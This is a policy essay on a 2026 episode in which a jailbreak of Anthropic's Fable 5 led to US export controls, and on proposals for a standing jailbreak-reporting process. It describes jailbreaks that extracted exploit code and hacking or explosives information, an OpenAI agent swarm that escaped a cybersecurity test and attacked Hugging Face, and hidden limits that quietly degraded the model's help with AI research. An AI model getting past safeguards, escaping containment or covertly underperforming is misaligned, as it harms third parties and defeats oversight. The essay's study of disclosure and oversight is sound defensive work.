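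The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial, and some of it is mixed. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the shutdown in a post on 14 June, which shows hostility but not that he influenced the Commerce Department. According to Breaking Defense (2026), his department had banned most other Anthropic products but made an exception for Mythos, so it evidently wanted the model's abilities more than it wanted to avoid the company.

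A dispute over Project Glasswing is a better candidate. The programme began in April with 12 partners and then added about 40 more American software companies. Anthropic later showed the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Then officials learned of about 50 more. Two summaries of the Post's reporting differ on how this happened. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic expanded the list after the approval, while Gizmodo writes that the extra organisations already had access when Anthropic disclosed them. The first account suggests that Anthropic went beyond what officials had agreed to, and the second that it had given them an incomplete list.

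One of the 50 was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off the firm's access when asked. According to the Post, the affair still damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic.

This may also explain who the suspected China-linked user of Mythos was. Albergotti's article for Semafor mentions only access to Mythos, which a Glasswing member has without a jailbreak. But Nolan summarises Semafor as reporting a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the same jailbreak that Amazon found, which would have made the danger much more urgent.

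The directive's scope suggests that the Glasswing dispute mattered. The directive covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, but Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable 5's classifiers, so getting past them reveals nothing new about it. Officials might have listed both models because they share the same weights, but concern about who was getting Mythos would better explain why they included it.

### Access, and the lack of a smaller tool

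Jassy could reach the Treasury Secretary the same day he decided to raise the problem. Sacks later described the source of the warning as a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government. A freelancer with the same finding would have had neither that access nor that trust, and probably could not have got a cabinet secretary to read it.

This kind of credibility doesn't depend much on technical evidence. Officials heard from technical people on both sides and believed those they already trusted. Moussouris's reading of Amazon's paper had little influence on officials who considered her a political opponent. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information Amazon obtained was "still a long way from dangerous".

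They might have found it harder to do so if developers and governments had shared a severity scale. But no such scale existed for any jailbreak of any model. UK AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.5 in six hours in April, and nobody took that model offline. The lack of a scale helps explain why the argument was so hard to settle, but it does much less to explain why officials started it.

The government probably used export controls for a simpler reason. The administration had just chosen not to give itself a milder power. Trump first delayed an executive order on reporting advanced AI releases, then issued a slimmed-down version that explicitly barred mandatory licensing (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). The order, signed on 2 June, created a voluntary 30-day period for agencies to examine new models before release, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.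 When officials wanted to compel Anthropic to act ten days later, they had to use a power from outside the order, and they chose export controls.

The two sides also came to disagree about the order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who say the government told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order. Officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" it. The vetting was voluntary, so it is unclear what honouring the order required. A 30-day period starting when Trump signed the order would have ended on 2 July, more than three weeks after the launch, though the government had been testing the safeguards for weeks before the launch.

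Even after their calls to Anthropic failed, officials had options that involved no compulsion. They could have published a warning, or asked Anthropic to widen the safety margin for a few weeks while CAISI tried the bypass on harder code. The published accounts describe demands to fix or withdraw the model, but don't mention either of these options. Sources told Axios that the speed of the technology and a clash of personalities had led the government to hastily use "a blunt instrument" instead of something more precise.

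### Anthropic's view of the finding

The simplest reason the report alone had produced no visible change by 12 June is that Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its statement that night, the company said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either entirely benign answers or minor findings with no benefit specific to Mythos. A developer that believes this will put a new report in the queue with the others.

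Anthropic also had a reason to resist once officials called. It argued that a standard of recalling any model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Accepting that standard for Fable 5 would have made the next model harder to defend, because it would have narrow jailbreaks too.

According to officials, this attitude did more to bring on the controls than the bypass did. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Officials told Fox Business much the same. A teaser for another story on The Information's page *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* quotes an official as saying that the directive was specific to Anthropic's response and that other companies were unlikely to face one.

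These officials were all anonymous, so some of the quotations may come from the same person. They were also defending a drastic decision that had already been made. If the NSA had sought controls before the launch, a more conciliatory Amodei might only have delayed those controls. But the officials' claim is plausible for a government that lacked the expertise or time to settle the technical question in a day. It is much easier to judge whether a company sounds willing to fix a problem than whether a jailbreak offers anything beyond GPT-5.5.

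The most likely explanation combines several of these. Anthropic thought the danger was low, so it was in no hurry. Jassy's standing got the finding to officials who already distrusted the company and whose only strong tool was a drastic one. Commercial motive may have played a part, but it isn't needed to explain the episode.

### Other complaints about Fable 5

Two other groups of outsiders challenged Fable 5's safeguards that week, and neither took its complaint to officials, as far as anyone has reported.

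A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, well known for jailbreaks, announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek, he said he had used several AI agents to write the prompts and had obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the system prompt. Anthropic disputed the claim. It said he had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined in conversation, an old weakness of nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It also reviewed recent traffic and found no sign that anyone had got past them.

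Anthropic's response is reasonable, but the company was judging its own product, and no outside expert appears to have checked its reasoning. A few days later it used much the same argument against Amazon's finding, saying the model's answers gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The argument had ended the matter with Pliny, but Amazon's finding still led to a shutdown. This was partly because Amazon's researchers had a working demonstration of an exploit. But Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, so who complained, and to whom, probably mattered much more than any difference in danger.

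The other complaint was about the hidden limits on AI research, which readers had found in the model's 319-page system card. Criticism spread within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes open-model researchers, a former Anthropic employee and Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic agreed the next day to make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

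Anthropic changed course because the critics were customers and respected researchers, they had the proof in Anthropic's own document, and the remedy was easy to make. The number of people affected was not the reason, since Anthropic had estimated that these limits would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Nobody had to establish that a flaw existed or how dangerous it was. Anthropic kept the restriction and only stopped hiding it, though it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

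A more serious case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. The evaluation organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part after escaping the limits of a cybersecurity test.

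The comparison is loose, because this was a failure of containment rather than a jailbreak by a user. Hugging Face could not have reported the flaw privately to the developer, because it didn't yet know that OpenAI was responsible. The order of events also doesn't prove that the disclosure prompted OpenAI's search. But once OpenAI had traced the attack, there could be no argument about capability gain like the one over Fable 5, because the agents had broken into a real company. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

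### A simple model of a developer's incentives

These cases differ in several ways at once, and a small model helps to separate them. Let H be the harm a developer expects if it leaves a flaw alone, measured by how much the developer minds it. Let p be the extra chance of a sanction if it leaves the flaw, S the cost of that sanction, and C the cost of fixing the flaw, including new false positives. The developer acts when:

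H + pS > C

The sanction need not come from a government. Angry customers who cancel their subscriptions count too.

All the numbers in this table are invented. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | H | p | S | H + pS | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor jailbreak, private report | 1 | 1% | 120 | 2.2 | 5 | Leave it |
| Same jailbreak, officials involved | 1 | 50% | 120 | 61 | 5 | Fix it |
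| Same jailbreak, officials demand withdrawal | 1 | 50% | 120 | 61 | 100 | Refuse |
| Hidden limits, angry customers | 1 | 50% | 20 | 11 | 1 | Change them |
| Agents attack another company | 200 | 50% | 100 | 250 | 50 | Contain them |

The flaw and the developer's opinion of it are the same in the first two rows, and only the chance of a sanction changes. The developer will fix the jailbreak once that chance exceeds (C − H)/S, here 4/120, or about 3%. A call from a cabinet secretary could easily raise the chance above that.

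The third row may explain why Anthropic kept Fable 5 online on 12 June even though officials had threatened it with export controls. The threatened sanction was, in effect, a forced withdrawal. If a developer loses 100 by withdrawing voluntarily and 120 by being forced to withdraw, it does better to keep arguing unless it thinks the sanction is at least 82.5% likely. A threat like this can give a developer a strong incentive to make a repair but only a weak one to withdraw the product.

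The real value of S is hard to estimate. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that (another invented number), 18 days offline would have cost around $160 million, or less if most customers switched to Opus 4.8. The damage to the company's reputation might have been greater. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the government could do something similar again, and that this could cause significant reputational harm whatever the outcome.

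The model leaves out a lot. Companies don't calculate like this in a crisis, and Anthropic's staff seem to care about preventing misuse for its own sake, which the model can represent only as a higher H. The model also assumes the developer knows p. On 12 June Anthropic apparently didn't know why the government was so alarmed, so it could easily have underestimated how close the directive was.

### When escalation helps, and what it costs

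The main argument for going to officials is that H is the developer's own estimate, and the developer may underestimate the danger because it is attached to its product or because most of the harm would fall on strangers. If Anthropic put the harm at 1 and the true figure was 50, a private report would leave a dangerous flaw in place, and the finder's only remedy would be to get someone else to take it seriously. Publishing the jailbreak can sometimes do this, but it also gives the jailbreak to attackers, which a confidential call to the government avoids.

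Escalation also led Anthropic to do more than add one new classifier. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic promised government evaluators help from its staff and a lot of computing power, on top of earlier access to new models and the new channel for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic had worked with the government for years and might have done some of this anyway, but it's hard to believe the timing was a coincidence.

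The trouble is that pS works just as well when the developer is right. Fixing a flaw that would do 1 of harm at a cost of 5 is a waste, and the threat of a sanction produces that repair as reliably as the useful one. Officials may also force a withdrawal when a repair would have been enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a share d of escalated findings really would do 50 of harm and the rest only 1, that escalation gets all of them fixed, and that it causes a needless withdrawal costing 120 in a fraction x of cases. The average benefit is then:

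45d − 4(1 − d) − 120x

If officials never overreact, escalation is worthwhile when just over 8% of the findings are dangerous, but that threshold rises to about 33% if they overreact one time in ten. The value of escalation therefore depends heavily on whether officials can tell dangerous findings from the rest, and in June they had a day to do so.

The actual response, which may have been an overreaction, harmed many people outside the dispute, including the defenders the open letter's signatories had spoken up for. One signatory, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response would have been to tell Anthropic and let it patch. Moussouris compared the episode to 2013, when countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered the reporting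 of vulnerabilities, and she was among the experts who then spent years negotiating exemptions. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as a warning against depending on American AI at all.

A second problem is that a company that wants to slow down a rival now knows that a call to officials about a jailbreak can do it, and every model has jailbreaks. The caller wouldn't need to lie, because it could choose which true findings to mention and when. Amazon had something to lose from the shutdown, but a competitor with no stake in Anthropic would not have, and if it had called in confidence, its name might never have come out.

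Finally, escalation may discourage people from looking for flaws, or companies from letting them look. Anyone who finds a minor bypass now has to consider that reporting it could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, including their own colleagues. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make labs less open with the government about their models. Linthicum also expected a "chilling effect" and thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model.

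So far there is little sign of any of this. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic promised outsiders more access. UK AISI missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, but nothing public connects that with the events of June. The evidence is weak either way, though, because testers who decide to keep quiet about a jailbreak don't usually announce that decision.

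## What would a standing process need, and how much of it exists?

A standing process is a procedure fixed in advance for receiving, judging and acting on reports, whoever sends them. No such process existed for AI safeguards in June 2026, so Amazon's finding reached the White House through a phone call and officials chose their response within a day. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a process because it had just lost its best product. Officials would have benefited too, because they had no published record they could use to answer the charge of retaliation.

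Such a process needs seven parts:

- one intake open to anyone, so that a freelancer's report gets the same start as a chief executive's
- independent reproduction, so that the public doesn't depend on the finder or the developer for an account of what the model did
- a severity rating that the developer doesn't set alone
- deadlines, so that a report can't sit in a queue indefinitely
- graded powers to order a remedy, so that officials can demand something short of withdrawal
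- a right of reply for the developer and the finder before anyone decides the outcome
- publication, so that outsiders can check the decision and learn from it

### Proposals for flaw reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deals mostly with how flaws are reported and received. It calls for a standard report form, rules on what researchers may do while testing, and developers who accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise legal protection to the people who send them. It also proposes better infrastructure for passing a report to every organisation the flaw might affect. At present, whoever finds a jailbreak has to work out which other models share it and contact each developer separately.

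Some of the same researchers have since built a tool for this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accept anonymous reports. The forms ask for 7 to 53 pieces of information, but most still omit details that developers need to reproduce a flaw, such as the version of the model and whether the finder used an app or the API.

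The tool, also called FLARE-AI, opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves abuse material, the report stops there and the tool directs the finder to the right authority, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, the finder has to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30, then downloads the report or sends it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases.

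This would save finders a lot of work, but FLARE-AI only delivers reports. A developer that receives one has no new duty to answer it. The tool's designers tried early versions with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) focuses more on what happens after a report arrives. In its scheme, the developer first publishes an extended model card that sets out the system's intent and scope. The intent states what the system should do, with measurable targets where possible. The scope lists known weaknesses that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

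A finder then submits example inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. It can also reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance if the finder picked unrepresentative examples. The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder. If the panel sides with the finder, it officially recognises the flaw, and the developer is supposed to start repairing it.

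The scheme also stores the examples and reruns them automatically on later versions. That would catch an old jailbreak that starts working again after a developer loosens a classifier.

For jailbreaks, the scope list is a weak point. Anthropic thinks no model can resist every jailbreak, so it could list narrow jailbreaks as a known weakness and leave the panel with nothing to judge. Cattell and colleagues would let popular uses of a model enter the scope even if the developer hadn't planned for them, but that doesn't stop a developer from excluding a type of attack. Their panel would mainly decide whether a flaw exists. To settle a dispute like the one in June, it would also need deadlines and a severity scale, such as the one Anthropic has drafted.

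Cattell's team planned a trial of the scheme for the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. McGregor and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of OLMo's safety programme judged the submissions and paid for those that showed the model's documentation needed changing. The trial showed that a developer can handle reports against a published model card, but OLMo is a fairly weak research model, so nobody had much reason to dispute the result.

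### The June order and the September accord

President Trump's order of 2 June created something that sounds like a common intake. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps distribute patches. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026). According to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a senior official told reporters that it would keep organisations from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would decide which to fix first.

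The clearinghouse is mainly for flaws that AI finds in other software. The order doesn't mention flaws in the AI's own safeguards, such as jailbreaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place to centralise information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, which could include jailbreaks. The order's wording is the better guide, and the law firm Wiley's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) is closer to it, describing Gold Eagle as a way to share vulnerabilities that advanced models have identified.

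Steptoe, another law firm, explains that anyone can report a vulnerability, anonymously if they like, through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The report is then referred to Gold Eagle. The institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, has published a note on jailbreaks before, so a freelancer could reasonably try this route, but the order doesn't oblige Gold Eagle to act on the report. Steptoe adds that reported vulnerabilities and suggested fixes are publicly visible on VINCE, which would be a bad way to handle a jailbreak that still works.

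Gold Eagle is unproven even for ordinary software. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' views that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. After the launch, the law firm Paul Hastings was still waiting for guidance on how Gold Eagle would operate and handle data, and it advised companies to check whether they had legal protection before sharing findings.

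The order's other main project is a voluntary framework for testing models before release. K&L Gates (2026) notes that it is separate from Gold Eagle. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The framework was due by 1 August. Under the order, the process begins when a developer approaches the government before launch, so someone who finds a jailbreak afterwards has no part in it.

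The White House accord of 29 September doesn't fill this gap, because its reported terms give outsiders no way to submit a jailbreak report. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might ask how a company handles jailbreak reports. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

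### Promises and legal duties

Of these arrangements, only Anthropic's promises to the government are triggered by a jailbreak itself. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, investigate quickly, share new safeguards for testing, join the clearinghouse, and show officials its threat reports before publication. But it set no deadline for investigating, and the promises don't bind other developers. Anthropic wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all the leading companies.

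Existing laws mostly focus on harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include injuries caused by stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Members of the public can report them too. But a working jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone doesn't qualify, so the law would not have required a report of Amazon's finding.

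California's law also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Anthropic's argument that GPT-5.5 could do the same work would therefore not have helped it under that exception.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature revised it to follow California's law closely, so it is unlikely to do much more than California's for someone who reports a jailbreak.

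The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. These duties also depend on harm, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act before any harm occurs. It can demand information, test a model itself, request mitigations, and restrict or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a risk, and companies that build on a model can lodge a complaint.

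Signatories of the EU code, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except for exceptional reasons. This limit is much better for researchers than the open-ended secrecy in Anthropic's bounty rules. However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a freelancer who happens to find a jailbreak may not be covered.

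| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Effect of an outsider's jailbreak report |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Operating, voluntary | None required, since it covers software vulnerabilities |
| Pre-release testing under the June order | Due by 1 August, voluntary | None |
| Anthropic's promises | Made on 30 June, voluntary | Notice to officials if Anthropic finds the jailbreak significant |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None unless a listed incident follows |
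| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting duties from January 2027 | Probably none unless a listed incident follows |
| EU AI Act | In force, enforceable since August | Nothing automatic, but it could lead to an alert or an investigation |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary for signatories | Protection and a publication limit for accepted evaluators |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | None in the reported terms |

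Europe has graded powers. The United States has a reporting channel that might accept a jailbreak, but no clear duty to act on it. CAISI can reproduce findings, as it did with Anthropic's repair, but only because developers cooperate. No country seems to have an independent body that must rate a reported jailbreak by a fixed date and publish the result.

### The Amazon report, step by step

Suppose all seven parts had existed in June and Amazon's researchers had filed their report on Wednesday 10 June. (The date they actually told Anthropic isn't public.) The timetable here is invented, but the facts of the case are real.

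The report goes to Anthropic and CAISI at the same moment, with a time stamp, so nobody can later dispute when either of them received it. Other companies with information about Fable 5 can add it to the same file. We would then learn whether the five that reportedly contacted officials had findings of their own. Jassy can still call the White House, but officials already have the report and a named team is working on it.

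CAISI then repeats the test with Amazon's code and prompts. It records how often the request for a repair succeeds, and logs how much of the exploit demonstration the model wrote and how much the researchers added by hand. The public accounts don't establish either of these.

Next, CAISI gives the same tasks to weaker models. This needn't take long, since Anthropic had already made such a comparison by the night of 12 June. Anthropic described the flaws at the time as previously known, minor and relatively simple, so CAISI also has to try the bypass on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can reliably find. A large gain would show up quickly, so a result by 17 June seems realistic if suitable code is ready in advance.

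Until that result arrives, the reviewers have to assume the bypass could be serious, so they give it a high provisional rating that expires after a week. For this to work, Anthropic's draft scale would have to let staff lower a rating.

Both sides put their case in writing during that week. Anthropic can argue that the finding is minor, but it must also say whether it will fix the flaw. A written answer would have prevented the dispute over whether Amodei refused. The government must explain the danger it sees. If its reasons are classified, reviewers with security clearance can read them, much as the panel that Cattell and colleagues propose can read a developer's confidential data.

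Meanwhile, officials order a temporary measure. Anthropic could send all requests to repair insecure code to Opus 4.8 for a week. This crude rule would annoy many programmers, but it would presumably take less time to set up than a new classifier, and everyone else could keep using Fable 5. The outcome would most likely have differed at this step, with a week of extra false positives instead of 18 days offline.

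A milder remedy also makes it safer to involve officials. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where officials overreacted one time in ten, escalation was worthwhile only if at least about 33% of findings were dangerous. If graded powers reduced overreactions to one in a hundred, that threshold would fall to about 11%.

The next step after 17 June depends on the harder test. If the bypass recovers little of Mythos 5's extra ability, the reviewers lower the rating and lift the temporary rule. Anthropic might then decide that no new classifier is worth the false positives. If the bypass recovers most of that ability, officials can limit Fable 5 to vetted users or withdraw it, this time with evidence. The process would then have left a dangerous model online for several days longer than the real directive did, with only a crude rule as a safeguard, and any careful review carries some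 risk of this kind.

The case ends with a public notice giving the rating, the number of attempts, the models used for comparison, and the remedy, but not the prompts.

The process might not have changed the outcome. Officials also worried about who had access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, and reviewing a Fable 5 jailbreak could not have resolved that concern. If Lutnick's goal was to take the models offline, as one unnamed official claimed, he could have ignored the review and signed the same letter. The process would have constrained him only if Congress had required it as a first step.

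### Objections

A central store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of what people write. But each organisation that receives a report keeps one, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, two recipients give a risk of about 2%, and two dozen give about 21%. The full prompts should therefore go only to the developer and one independent tester, and everyone else should get a general description until there is a fix. This makes it harder for other companies to check their own models, so the tester would have to do it for them. Part of the risk already exists, since bounty platforms and developers have collections of jailbreaks today.

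Weak reports could also overwhelm the reviewers, especially now that a language model can write a convincing false report in seconds. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written submissions. A form with only six required fields would make it easier to submit such reports in large numbers.

Automatic checks would greatly reduce the work of reviewing reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 reports arrive in a month, 10 of them serious, and that a full review takes eight hours. Reviewing everything would take 8,000 hours, or about 50 full-time staff. If an automatic rerun of the submitted prompts removes 90% of the weak reports and wrongly removes 10% of the serious ones, 108 reports remain, and five or six people can review them. The rerun also rejects one serious report, which is a good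 reason to let finders appeal. An appeal should require new evidence, or finders would resubmit most of the 892 rejected reports.

The objection that officials may act politically under any procedure is harder to answer. The June order, for example, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI, through no publicly visible process, to limit the release of its latest model. A formal review might even make things worse if officials could fill the panel with allies and present a political decision as a technical one.

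A procedure can still make political action harder. An official who overrules a published rating has to explain why, and a court has a record to examine. Fixed terms for panel members and the same deadlines for every developer would also help. None of this would stop a determined president, but many bad decisions come from haste or misunderstanding, and Anthropic thought at first that the June directive was one of them.

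Finally, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one and remove its safeguards by training it further, so a repair deadline achieves little. Reports can still help companies that host the model to put their own classifiers around it, and help the developer decide what to change in the next version. But for open models, most of the effort has to come before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.
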